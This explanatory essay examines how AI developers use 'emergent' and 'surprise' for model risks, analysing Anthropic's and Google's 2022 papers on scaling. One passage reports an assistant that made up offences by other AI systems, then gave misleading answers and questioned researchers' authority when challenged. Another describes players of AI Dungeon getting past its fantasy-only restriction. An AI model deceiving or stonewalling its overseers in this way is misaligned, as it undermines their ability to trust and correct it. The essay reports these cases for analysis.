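# How AI developers have used "emergent" and "surprise" to describe the risks of their models

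## What "emergent" can mean and how to tell which meaning a text uses

Companies that build large AI models often use the words "emergent" and "surprise" to describe their models' risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, opens a section on risky behaviour with the sentence "Novel capabilities often emerge in more powerful models". A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. People outside the company have few other ways to learn how dangerous a model is, so it matters what a sentence like this one commits the company to.

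The sentence's meaning depends on what the capabilities are being compared with. If they are novel compared with those of smaller models, the sentence means that an ability appears at some point as models get larger. If they are novel compared with the aims of the training, it means that the developers got an ability they had not set out to produce. Or the capabilities may be new only to the people examining the model, who had never tested for them. All three readings are probably true at least some of the time, but they call for different precautions.

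### Some basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, a program has the model predict each next word in a huge body of text and adjusts every parameter to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The loss measures the model's error. If the model assigns the correct word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69; if it assigns a probability of one in twenty, the loss is about 3.0. Researchers report the average loss over a large amount of text.

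A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this average loss from the model's size, its data and the computing power used to train it. A simple version is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in C then cuts the loss by the same proportion. Such formulas have worked well for models of very different sizes. But the loss is averaged over all the text, and three-digit sums are a very small part of it, so a formula can predict the average accurately and still be of very little use for predicting how well a model does sums.

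After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data or feedback. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 towards answers that human raters preferred. Few-shot prompting, by contrast, changes no parameters. The user puts a few worked examples and a new case in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. A skill that appears this way may be one that nobody trained the model for, which is why few-shot results are so prominent in the literature on emergence.

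### Five senses of the word

At least five uses of "emergent" turn up in writing about AI models, and it helps to have a name for each.

- Sharp scaling sense: an ability stays near zero or chance as models grow and then rises steeply. Example: successive models fail at three-digit addition until one gets most sums right.
- Scale-threshold sense: smaller models lack an ability and larger ones have it, with no claim about how steep the rise is. Example: a small model cannot summarise a contract, a much larger one can, and nobody has tried the sizes in between.
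- Untargeted sense: the developers did not aim the training at the thing, whether or not the training data contained it. Example: a model built to predict web text produces plausible chess moves.
- Newly observed sense: people have only now noticed the thing or tested for it. Example: a year after release, a user finds that asking a model to "think step by step" improves its arithmetic.
- Interaction sense: an effect arises from many parts or agents acting on one another. Example: several banks take advice from the same model, make the same bet, and create a risk that no single bank would have created.

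The two senses that concern scale are easy to confuse. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the field its most familiar definition, which requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that this definition leaves out suddenness, although the 2022 paper clearly treats suddenness as part of the idea. Taken literally, the definition would cover skills that develop gradually, such as those a professional basketball player has but lacked at age five.

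Whether a rise counts as steep also depends on the scoring. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Suppose that an answer has three digits, that the test gives credit only when all of them are right, and that the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The score is then p³, and the three results correspond to values of p of roughly 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The first step in size is about a doubling and the second is more than a thirteenfold increase. On these assumptions, p rose by about 0.19 per doubling in the first step and 0.13 per doubling in the second, so improvement at single digits slowed, if anything, while the score jumped from 8% to 80%.

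Real digit errors are not independent and some sums have four digits, so this is only an illustration. Researchers at Stanford did the comparison properly in 2023 and, as CSET recounts, found that accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly. The smoother measure offers a chance to anticipate the leap, but the leap is still real for someone who needs correct sums. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters for many dangerous tasks, since a cyberattack that almost works does little harm.

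### Definitions in the research papers

Researchers have used "emergent" no more consistently than companies have. In *Position*, a critique of loose claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) found at least four definitions of emergent properties in use and showed that one of them can be read in two ways. The numbers in the table are theirs, and the right-hand column matches each definition to the senses above.

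| Definition | A property is emergent if ... | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | the model has it without explicit training for it | Untargeted |
| 3.2 | the model learned it from the pre-training data | None of the five; "learned" would do |
| 3.3 | smaller models lack it and larger models have it | Scale-threshold |
| 3.4 | it fits 3.3 and also appears abruptly, at a size nobody could foresee | Sharp scaling, plus a claim of surprise |
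| 3.5 | the model saw no training data for it | Untargeted, in the strictest form |
| 3.6 | the developers were unaware of it, even if the data taught it | Untargeted, and often newly observed |

Definitions 3.1 and 3.2 are nearly opposites, though "emergent" has been used for both. The split of 3.1 into 3.5 and 3.6 is more useful for reading company documents. "We did not train the model to do this" can mean that the ability was absent from the data (3.5) or that the developers did not know what was in the data (3.6). Rogers and Luccioni use the example of chess. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can produce moves that look plausible but are often illegal, roughly as one would expect from a system trained on a web full of game records. Calling this ability emergent in the sense of 3.6 would mean only that the developers did not know those records were in the data.

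Absence from the data is a far stronger claim, and nobody has established it. A researcher would have to show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for what the model does. Outsiders cannot start on this when a company keeps its data secret. Rogers and Luccioni argue that even with open data, there is no method for tracing how much training evidence, and of what kind, a given output depends on. They add that writing new test questions does not solve the problem, because a newly worded question can still closely resemble something in the training text. They conclude that they know of no evidence for emergent properties in the sense of 3.5.

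That seems right about the science. The distinction matters less for risk than it may seem, since instructions for making a poison are as dangerous when the model learned them from a chemistry forum as when it worked them out itself. It does affect the remedy, because a developer can filter a forum out of the training data, but filtering doesn't help much with instructions that were never in the data.

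Rogers and Luccioni object to the definitions about scale on different grounds. Some supposedly emergent abilities appear in smaller models that get enough help with the format of the task. The published curves also often have very few points, because model families have tended to come in sizes like 13, 70 and 150-odd billion parameters. Rogers and Luccioni expect that sizes in between would fill in a smooth line. Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, grants in his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that this is reasonable in theory. But he replies that if a curve is flat up to some size and then climbs, nobody could have predicted the climb from the flat part. He has a case on that narrower point, but it only concerns forecasting from one kind of score, and the arithmetic above shows how much can change in a model while its score stays flat.

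Krakauer and colleagues, writing from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, find similar confusion. In their survey, "emergent" refers either to sudden or surprising jumps in accuracy with scale or to capacities that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Their conclusion adds a third type of claim, that a model trained only to predict the next token has formed an internal "world model". The usual example, which involved no increase in scale, is a network that was trained only on legal move sequences from the board game Othello and turned out to hold a representation of the board.

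Krakauer and colleagues think none of this is enough to call an ability emergent. In physics, a property is emergent when a shorter description of the whole system, in new variables, predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. For example, engineers can use pressure and mass to calculate the flow of water without tracking its molecules. This definition does not require suddenness. When someone adds the last missing loop to a half-written program and it starts working, its performance jumps discontinuously, but they would not call the jump emergent. Before applying the word to a language model, they would want to see the new, simpler organisation inside the network. They also list what the two more common claims assume: that the ability is really new and does not rest on memorised examples, that simpler models lack it, and that its appearance was unexpected given the data and the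 model's size. In their judgement, nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

Other writers define "emergent" differently. The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the full sense, because they come from many simple units working together and belong to no single unit. CSET likewise treats every ability of a neural network as emergent in the older meaning, since people design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) require more than a sudden improvement on one task. Several tasks should improve together, and the model should at that moment have learned some structure that they share. They deliberately exclude the untargeted sense.

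Two senses of "emergent" often appear in the same paragraph, so sorting papers by definition would be misleading. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an article by contributors to the 2022 paper, presents multiplying two-digit numbers as something GPT-3 was not explicitly trained to do and, in the next sentence, as something only sufficiently large models could do. Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), called GPT-3's few-shot performance "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", which combines a claim about training with one about what people expected. They also wrote that GPT-2, the smaller predecessor, had shown very faint signs of being able to follow a prompt, so the ability was not wholly absent in the smaller model.

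### What follows from each sense

If an ability is emergent in the sharp scaling sense, tests on small models may mislead. A developer could find no sign of the ability at three model sizes, then build a fourth, larger model that is dangerous. If the ability is emergent only in the scale-threshold sense, the larger model still needs its own tests, but a trend across the smaller models may warn the developer in advance.

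The untargeted sense of "emergent" does not refer to size or speed. It implies that a model can have abilities beyond its list of training goals, so a company cannot rule out help with a cyberattack just because it never tried to teach hacking. An untargeted ability can still be foreseeable; for example, anyone who knew how many chess games are on the web could have guessed that a model might learn to play chess.

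When a text uses "emergent" to mean newly observed, readers can conclude only that earlier testing was incomplete. That is less alarming than a sudden jump, but older models already in wide use may also have the ability, so someone should go back and check them. CSET makes the related point that tests can generally show that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent.

In the interaction sense, what "emergent" implies about risk depends on what the parts are. If they are the units inside one network, the word doesn't indicate risk, because it describes every ability the network has, including harmless ones. Rogers and Luccioni note that it would also describe a simple program for rating film reviews. If the parts are separate models, or models and people, testing one model by itself may miss the effect altogether.

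An invented case shows that an ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. A developer trains four models, each ten times the size of the one before. It does not specifically train them to recognise authors by their style, although the training data contains many signed essays. The four models would score 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% if asked to pick the author of an anonymous paragraph from ten candidates, where guessing would score 10%. Nobody tests this ability until eight months after the largest model's release, when a journalist uses that model to identify an anonymous blogger. The developer's next report describes the ability as emergent.

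The ability is emergent in the untargeted and newly observed senses. It is not emergent in the sharp scaling sense, because the score rose by fifteen points each time and the fourth model's score could have been predicted from the first three. In the scale-threshold sense, the answer depends on the pass mark: at 60% only the largest model has the ability, and at 15% they all do. A reader who took "emergent" to mean a sudden leap would wrongly conclude that testing the smaller models could not have helped, although a single afternoon of testing would have been enough to predict the result.

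The opposite combination is also possible. Another developer might fine-tune its models on long multiplication, test each size as it is trained, and record scores of 2%, 2%, 3% and 90%. The jump to 90% is very sharp, but the developer was training for this ability and noticed it immediately.

### Four questions for each text

Readers have to work out from the surrounding text which meaning of "emergent" is intended. Four questions help most with the company documents that follow.

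1. What do the authors call emergent: a capability, conduct or a risk?
2. What evidence do they show?
3. Did the training aim at it?
4. Did anyone record a forecast beforehand?

Capability is what a model can do, and conduct is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but never do so unasked, so evidence of the ability is not evidence of the tendency. A risk depends on both, and on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place. Scaling curves, which make up most of the research evidence on emergence, nearly all measure capability.

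A curve over many model sizes can support a claim in the sharp scaling sense, especially if the sharp change appears under more than one scoring method. Results from two sizes can support at most the scale-threshold sense. A demonstration on one model shows that the model has the ability, but not how the ability depends on scale. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what the training aimed at, and a developer's statement that it did not aim at an ability is different from a statement that the data did not contain it.

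The question about forecasts is needed because a "surprise" is a mismatch between an outcome and what someone expected. Measuring that mismatch requires a record of the expectation, since people remember their own past expectations badly. CSET describes such records from forecasting competitions for real money run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. In 2021 the forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. A year later, their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. Models kept improving in the meantime, so the size of a surprise depends on the forecaster as well as the model.

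Whether an ability seems unpredictable also depends on whether anyone tried to forecast it. Wei contrasts some GPT-4 results, which could be predicted from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power, with other abilities that nobody could predict even from models that used half the computing power. He attributes the difference to the abilities themselves. Rogers and Luccioni answer that the comparison is unfair because OpenAI knew in advance which evaluation it wanted to predict and had worked specifically on making its scaling predictable, while the unpredictable cases came from a collection of tests for which nobody had planned a forecast.

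## Anthropic's 2022 paper on predictability and surprise

In February 2022 Anthropic published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, in which Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that developers can forecast a large model's loss very accurately, but cannot forecast which specific abilities it will have, what people will put into it or what it will output. OpenAI cited the paper a year later in the GPT-4 system card.

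The paper's argument is partly economic. A developer that knows the scaling law can calculate the cost of training a model to a given loss and compare it with the likely return, so even a very large training run becomes a fairly safe investment. But the developer can't predict which harms the model will cause. Companies therefore have strong reasons to build and release models whose effects they don't understand, and Ganguli and colleagues thought this was already happening. By January 2022, less than two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3, they counted ten language models with more than 100 billion parameters.

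### Three kinds of surprise

Ganguli and colleagues describe four features of large generative models, only one of which, smooth general capability scaling, makes the models predictable. As developers increase a model's size, data and computing power together, the loss falls along a power law with only tiny deviations, and models with a lower loss tend to do better on many tasks. The improvement on tasks holds only on average, and they add in a footnote that it does not imply smooth progress on any particular task.

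The other features are abrupt specific capability scaling, open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. Abrupt scaling means that the ability to do a particular task can appear suddenly at some model size. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. A sudden improvement on one task may barely change the average loss. Suppose that one word in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model's loss on those words drops from 3.0 to 0.1. The model's probability for the right answer rises from about 5% to about 90%, but the average loss falls by only 0.00003. Average losses at the time were around 2 or higher, so nobody would notice the change on a scaling curve.

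Open-ended inputs cause a separate problem. People can type anything into a language model, so it may have an ability that nobody knows about until someone happens to ask for it. Ganguli and colleagues think the creators and users of a finished model may be unaware of most of its capabilities. They add that this problem gets worse as models get larger, but it doesn't depend on a jump in capability.

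"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" calls a model's outputs open-ended when they are hard to predict or control even if the model and the prompt stay the same. As an example, Anthropic's researchers asked an AI assistant with 52 billion parameters to say something offensive. It replied with a list of other AI systems' offences, some of which it had made up. When they asked if it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority to ask.

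So a developer can be wrong about what its next model will be able to do, what its current model can already do, or what that model will say next. An abrupt jump in ability is emergent in the sharp scaling sense. An ability discovered through an unusual prompt is emergent in the newly observed sense, and usually in the untargeted sense too. The odd reply about offensive AI systems is an example of unreliable conduct and isn't emergent in any of the five senses. The developer might have known that the model could produce it.

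Each kind of surprise also calls for different precautions. Training models at intermediate sizes would help a developer anticipate a jump in ability, but not the response to a prompt that nobody has tried. Running one prompt a thousand times shows how much the replies vary but reveals very little about the model's other abilities. Because the paper's thesis calls all of these "unpredictability", readers can easily take evidence for one kind of surprise as evidence for the others.

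### How abrupt were the abrupt examples?

Ganguli and colleagues illustrate abrupt scaling with three sets of published results from other developers. On the three-digit addition test described earlier, the largest GPT-3 model scored 80%, while every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the AI company DeepMind tested its Gopher language models. Those below 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. The third set comes from a family of Google models that write short programs. The share of their programs that solved the problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

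How sudden these changes are depends on how far apart in size the models were. The table's last column shows how much the score would have gained with each doubling of size if it had risen steadily between the two models.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio of sizes | Gain per doubling, if steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion | 13.5 | 19 points |
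| MMLU (Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion | over 46 | about 5 points |
| Writing programs (Google) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion | 2.0 | 7 points |

The Gopher result is the weakest evidence of a jump. The score may have risen suddenly from 30% to 60% at 200 billion parameters or gained five points with every doubling, and the figures fit both possibilities equally well. A blog post on the same published results, discussed below, treats a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the step before the full model, which still leaves a fortyfold gap in size. Guessing also hides some of the early progress. On an exam with four options per question, a model that knows one answer in fifteen and guesses the rest will score 30%, and a model that knows seven in fifteen will score 60%.

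The improvement in addition is more plausibly abrupt, since the score rose 72 points over fewer than four doublings. But a test that gives credit only for a fully correct sum can make steady progress look sudden, as the earlier arithmetic on single digits showed.

The program-writing models are the only pair close in size. Their size doubled and their score slightly more than doubled, so the score was roughly proportional to size. If it were exactly proportional, a model with 10 billion parameters would score 0.9%, one with 68 billion would score 6% and one with 138 billion would score 12%. The paper's graphs show size on a logarithmic scale, with 1, 10 and 100 billion equally spaced, and on that scale even a proportional increase looks flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply. Someone who saw the 6% score and guessed that doubling the size would double the score would have been off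 by only one percentage point.

There were too few models to tell whether the curves were smooth. According to Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills*, the Stanford researchers who found smooth progress on single digits argued that too few test examples can also make a curve look jagged.

Ganguli and colleagues conclude that large models may have harmful capabilities that smaller ones lack, and that these "may be difficult to anticipate". The first claim requires only that capabilities be emergent in the scale-threshold sense, and their examples support this well, at least for what they call "relatively anodyne" skills. But a steep performance curve doesn't show whether anyone could have anticipated those capabilities.

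### The recidivism experiment

In the paper's most detailed experiment, a language model predicts whether a person under arrest will commit another crime. Ganguli and colleagues do not think anyone should use a language model for this. They chose the task because its potential for harm is obvious and developers would not normally think to test for it.

The data cover more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had used the records to investigate COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending within two years. COMPAS uses 137 features of the defendant and their criminal record. Race isn't one of them, though some of the features may be correlated with it. ProPublica found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Other researchers then gave short descriptions of defendants to people with little or no experience of criminal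 justice, whose predictions had similar faults.

Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of increasing size the same descriptions of defendants. Each description included the defendant's sex, age, current charge, earlier convictions and juvenile charges, followed by the question of whether this person would commit another crime within two years. A second version of the prompt added the defendant's race. Both versions began with 50 examples that included the real outcomes. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and checked its answer against what the defendant had done.

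The models became more accurate as they grew. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Adding race to the description did not significantly change accuracy, but it widened the gap between Black and white defendants in the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend who were predicted to. The largest model's rate was 1.5 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants without race in the prompt, and 2.21 times as high with it. For COMPAS, it was 1.92 times as high.

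The model's ratio of 2.21 was less equal than COMPAS's, but the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both Black and white defendants. In a footnote, Ganguli and colleagues give its false positive rates, with race included, as 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The model's two rates give a ratio of about 2.4, so one of the published figures may be slightly off.) On another measure, which compares accuracy for the two groups, they found no clear trend with model size. They also caution that no algorithm can be fair by every measure at once, and that records like these contain errors and biases.

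Ganguli and colleagues introduce the experiment as an example of how "harmful abilities can emerge quietly in unexpected ways" as models scale, and add that "such abrupt emergence" probably occurs in many other contexts. But their curves don't support the word "abrupt". They report that from about 12 billion parameters the ratio of false positive rates "increases smoothly", and nothing in their description of the accuracy suggests a jump either.

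The rising ratio is fairly easy to explain. A small model that can't tell defendants apart will flag both groups at about the same rate, so its ratio should be close to 1. Once a model learns to use information such as earlier convictions, it will tend to pick up the same inequalities as any other program that learns from those records. COMPAS had a high ratio even though it wasn't given defendants' race. Ganguli and colleagues similarly suggest that the model probably combined bias in the 50 examples with bias from pre-training. Krakauer and colleagues would call this "knowledge-in" emergence, their term for properties that come from a system's complex structure, inputs or environment rather than from simple, uniform parts.

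The experiment does support the untargeted sense, because nobody had built these models to predict crime. It also supports the newly observed sense. Anyone who thought to ask could have found the ability, and Ganguli and colleagues suspect that language models have many other undiscovered "skills". They can't claim that the training text held nothing relevant, though, because ProPublica had put its data and code online. The experiment also gives the scale-threshold sense a little support, since a researcher whose largest model had 6 billion parameters would have missed most of the growth in the ratio.

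### Toxic text and a fantasy game

In their outline of the paper, Ganguli and colleagues promise examples of "harmful and toxic outputs emerging with scale". To measure toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language), they took 1,000 snippets of text from the internet, half of them toxic, and had models of various sizes write 25 continuations of each. An automatic detector then scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. After adjusting for the toxicity of the snippets, they found that the score "increases smoothly and significantly with model size".

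"Emerging" here means only that something increases. Smaller models also produced toxic text, so the word doesn't fit even in the sense of appearing only above a certain scale, unless one sets a cutoff score for toxicity. The effects were small, at a few hundredths of a point. Ganguli and colleagues say that they don't know how a human reader would perceive a difference of that size, and that toxicity detectors can be biased. The finding is still useful, and DeepMind had seen a very similar trend in its own models. But developers can extrapolate a smooth trend, so toxicity is an odd example for a paper about surprise, except that it shows a model can get worse in one respect while its loss improves.

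The case of AI Dungeon fits better. The makers of this text adventure game had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, so a product that seemed to have one purpose gave them what Ganguli and colleagues call "general backdoor access to GPT-3". Scale played no part, because the model had not grown or changed between the time the game's makers thought it was confined to fantasy and the time players showed otherwise.

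AI Dungeon is a clear example of the newly observed sense, although players mainly discovered a way around a restriction. GPT-3's general abilities were already well known, and it's doubtful that players got "the full range" of them, as the paper claims. In a post quoted in the reference list, Nick Walton, who created the game, calls it a poor test of GPT-3 in general because GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt. The example still shows developers that narrowing a model's job does not necessarily narrow what it can do.

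### From "unusual" to "paradoxical"

In the version they posted in February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that large models have "an unusual combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable capabilities, inputs and outputs. In the version for a conference in Seoul that June, they called the combination "paradoxical". They gave the same evidence, with the same numbers, in both versions.

"Unusual" is a better word than "paradoxical" for this combination. A paradox seems as if it can't be true, but the paper explains in its first few pages that average loss can be predictable while performance on a single task isn't, because any one task is a tiny slice of what the model does. Stock markets, epidemics and life insurance also combine fairly steady averages with individual cases that nobody can predict. Scaling laws were only ever formulas for the average loss, but "paradoxical" suggests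 that they were expected to cover individual tasks and somehow failed to.

Anthropic did not adopt the new wording elsewhere, so the change may not mean much. Its short memo for policymakers, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (September 2022), cites the conference version but uses "unusual" again. Anthropic's web page for the paper also still used "unusual" in September 2026.

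In the memo, Anthropic tells policymakers that "developers can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge" as they scale up models, and gives the example that the ability to do a task can emerge abruptly with size. The memo omits AI Dungeon and the recidivism experiment. It does mention that people can use the models for purposes nobody explicitly trained them for, which is the untargeted sense, but it presents this as a strength. An official who read only the memo would probably conclude that the danger lies in sudden jumps in ability and that a model is safe from surprises once its size is fixed, though the full paper gives good reasons to think otherwise.

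Deep Ganguli, the paper's first author, was more careful in one of his remarks to a reporter the following March. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) quotes him as saying that researchers don't know in which applications a capability for harm will arise, "either smoothly or unpredictably". This at least allows for harms that rise smoothly, as they did in both of the paper's experiments on harm. He also treats "smoothly" and "unpredictably" as opposites, which they aren't, since toxicity rose smoothly but could still have surprised someone who had never measured it.

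Elsewhere in the interview, Ganguli went further than the paper's results. "Larger models abruptly become more biased," he told Quanta Magazine, referring to results on BBQ, a test for social bias. That may be true of BBQ, but the article gives no scores, and bias in the paper's recidivism experiment grew smoothly. Ganguli added that telling the model not to rely on stereotypes made it less biased. If a sentence in the prompt is enough to reduce the bias, then part of what looked like a property of large models depends on how people use them, and the size of the effect will depend heavily on the tester's prompt.

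### Did anyone try to predict the jumps?

Ganguli and colleagues claim that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". Their evidence is a set of curves that researchers drew after the models existed. A steep rise in such a curve doesn't show that a forecaster would have missed it. Nobody had recorded a prediction for GPT-3's addition and then seen it fail. Abrupt events can be predictable. For example, astronomers can give the time of a total solar eclipse decades in advance, even though the sky darkens within minutes.

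A fair test of surprise would not be hard to run. Researchers could hide the largest model's scores and show forecasters the task, the scoring rule and the smaller models' results, ideally including the probabilities those models gave to the right answers. The forecasters would then predict the hidden scores, and the size of their errors would measure the surprise.

The paper comes closest to making a forecast in an appendix, with an extrapolation from a smooth trend. Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict how people would rate films on a scale of 1 to 5, given a few facts about each person and some of their other ratings. The typical error fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, compared with 0.82 for the best specialised system. They calculated that, if the trend continued, a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system. This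 is about 15,000 times the size of their 52-billion-parameter model, so they concluded that nobody was likely to sell such a model for several years. They also called the results "surprising", because the language models had about a hundredth as much training data as the specialised system, but they didn't say what error they had expected.

Near its end, "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" asks whether "any leading indicators" predict when a jump in capability is about to occur. This is a good question, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that specific capabilities can't be predicted. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody had yet shown how to predict them.

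The best reply to this objection is that somebody did try. In spring 2022, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, used published results to test whether recent progress on a task predicts future progress. It compared the improvement on each task between a small Gopher model and the 7-billion-parameter one with the improvement between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. The correlation was about zero, both on MMLU and on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. If some tasks are easy and others hard, tasks with a large first improvement should also have had a large second one. For Google's PaLM models, the improvement from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the improvement from 62 to 540 billion.

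Readers of the post raised several problems. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. If a model's true score is 30%, chance alone will often move its result on 100 questions by four or five points, which is as large as many of the differences between the small models. The small models also scored close to what guessing would give, so their scores held little information. The results for all the tasks in each comparison came from the same few models, so sixty tasks are far from sixty independent experiments.

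The writer responded to the point about noise by arguing that noise alone should produce a negative correlation between successive improvements. If the 7-billion-parameter model gets lucky on one subject, its improvement over the smaller model will look too large, and the next improvement will look too small. The correlation was zero. But as one reader replied in the comments on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, this may just mean that a real pattern cancelled out the noise. In that case past progress does contain some information about future progress, and a better method might extract it.

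The post is good evidence against the simple forecast that a task's next gain in accuracy will be like its last. This was an obvious method to try in 2022, so its failure gives the paper some support. But it does not show that every method would fail, especially not methods that use the probabilities underlying the accuracy score. Alex Tamkin, whom Ganguli and colleagues thank for comments on their drafts, later stressed in Nautilus "how important it is to build a science of prediction" for these models. Building such a science would have little point if the jumps were unpredictable in principle.

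A better defence of the paper is that language models accept open-ended inputs, and developers have to think of a task before they can forecast performance on it. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine, "To study emergent phenomena, you have to have a case in mind," and nobody had recidivism in mind when training a general language model. Even a perfect method for predicting scores would not have helped a developer who never thought of that test. This kind of surprise doesn't require scores to rise abruptly, and the objection about missing forecasts hardly applies to it, because the difficulty is knowing what to forecast.

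### What Anthropic asked for

The paper ends with five proposals, mostly for governments, funders and developers. The proposals do not all depend on the same meaning of "emergent", and only one depends on sudden jumps in capability.

Ganguli and colleagues want governments to give academics enough computing power to study large models, for example through subsidised national research clouds. At the time, the largest language models that anyone could download for free had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, a tenth or less of what companies were building. Training a leading model cost between one and ten million dollars, far less than the five billion spent on the Large Hadron Collider. The proposal relies on the scale-threshold sense of "emergent", because if small models had all the same abilities and faults as large ones, academics could study the small ones instead. The argument holds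 whether the differences appear suddenly or gradually.

Ganguli and colleagues also ask for better evaluation tools, especially tests that search across many prompts for new capabilities instead of measuring a fixed list of known ones. The relevant senses here are "newly observed" and "untargeted". The case for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave before its release, rests on the same two senses and on the variability of outputs. They suggest that developers set up internal red teams, publish their methods and pay outsiders who find repeatable ways to break a model. In the February version, they justified both proposals, evaluation tools and red teaming, by open-endedness alone. In the conference version, they added scale to the case for evaluation tools and wrote that smooth and abrupt scaling "perhaps" compounds the problem that red teaming addresses.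 The addition is reasonable, but the proposals were sound without it.

Only the proposal for a systematic study of abrupt jumps depends on the sharp scaling sense. The study would examine how often jumps occur, on which tasks and why. Ganguli and colleagues offered only an anecdotal estimate, that jumps affect a minority of tasks but "are not especially rare". Quanta Magazine later put the figure at about 5% of the tasks in BIG-bench. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that researchers could also look for the causes inside the network, by reverse-engineering its computations. If such a study found warning signs, some of the capabilities that they call unpredictable would become predictable, and their thesis would be less true.

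Finally, Ganguli and colleagues ask developers and governments to experiment with new forms of oversight. A company might elect board members who represent civil society or academia, or set up a body that can publicly censure it. Governments might monitor what released models can do and support independent audits. The case for these proposals rests on the commercial incentives they describe, not on any sense of "emergent". It would be at least as strong if every harm were predictable, because a company can foresee a harm and still expect to make money from the model that causes it.

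## Google's 2022 paper on emergent abilities and its passage on risk

In June 2022, four months after Anthropic's paper, sixteen researchers from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In their summary, they conclude from this definition that nobody can predict such abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". For a developer worried about risk, this conclusion matters more than the definition, because it suggests that testing small models gives no warning of the abilities that emerge in larger ones.

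### Does the "thus" follow?

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. That definition alone doesn't imply that emergent abilities are unpredictable. No three-year-old can reach a shelf two metres up and most adults can, yet a growth chart gives a fair idea of when a child will manage it. A parent who records only whether the child reached the shelf will have a long row of failures and then a success, but one who measures the child's height can anticipate the success.

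The conclusion holds only if the score stays flat as models grow and the forecaster has nothing but that score. Wei and colleagues seem to have this situation in mind. They go on to describe curves that stay near chance up to some critical size and then climb, and they compare the change to a phase transition in physics. In that case the conclusion is true but modest, because extrapolating a flat curve predicts no improvement.

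"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" makes a stronger claim elsewhere. Its introduction drops "simply" and any mention of extrapolation, and states that certain tasks "cannot be predicted ahead of time". It cites Anthropic's paper for this, but that paper does not establish it. In the discussion, "unpredictable" takes on two meanings beyond the careful opening definition, which is about model size: nobody explicitly included the tasks in pre-training (the untargeted sense), and nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do (the newly observed sense).

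The paper's appendix also contains evidence against the stronger claim. Wei and colleagues took six BIG-bench tasks on which scores had jumped and measured the models' loss on the correct answers. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They add that this did not enable them to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Their inability to do so by 2022 doesn't show that it is impossible.

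### Arithmetic and word meanings

Wei and colleagues mostly collected other people's results and looked for performance curves that fit their definition of emergence. Their main table lists a total of 22 abilities and prompting or training techniques, plus "many" BIG-bench tasks, and gives the smallest model size at which each one appeared.

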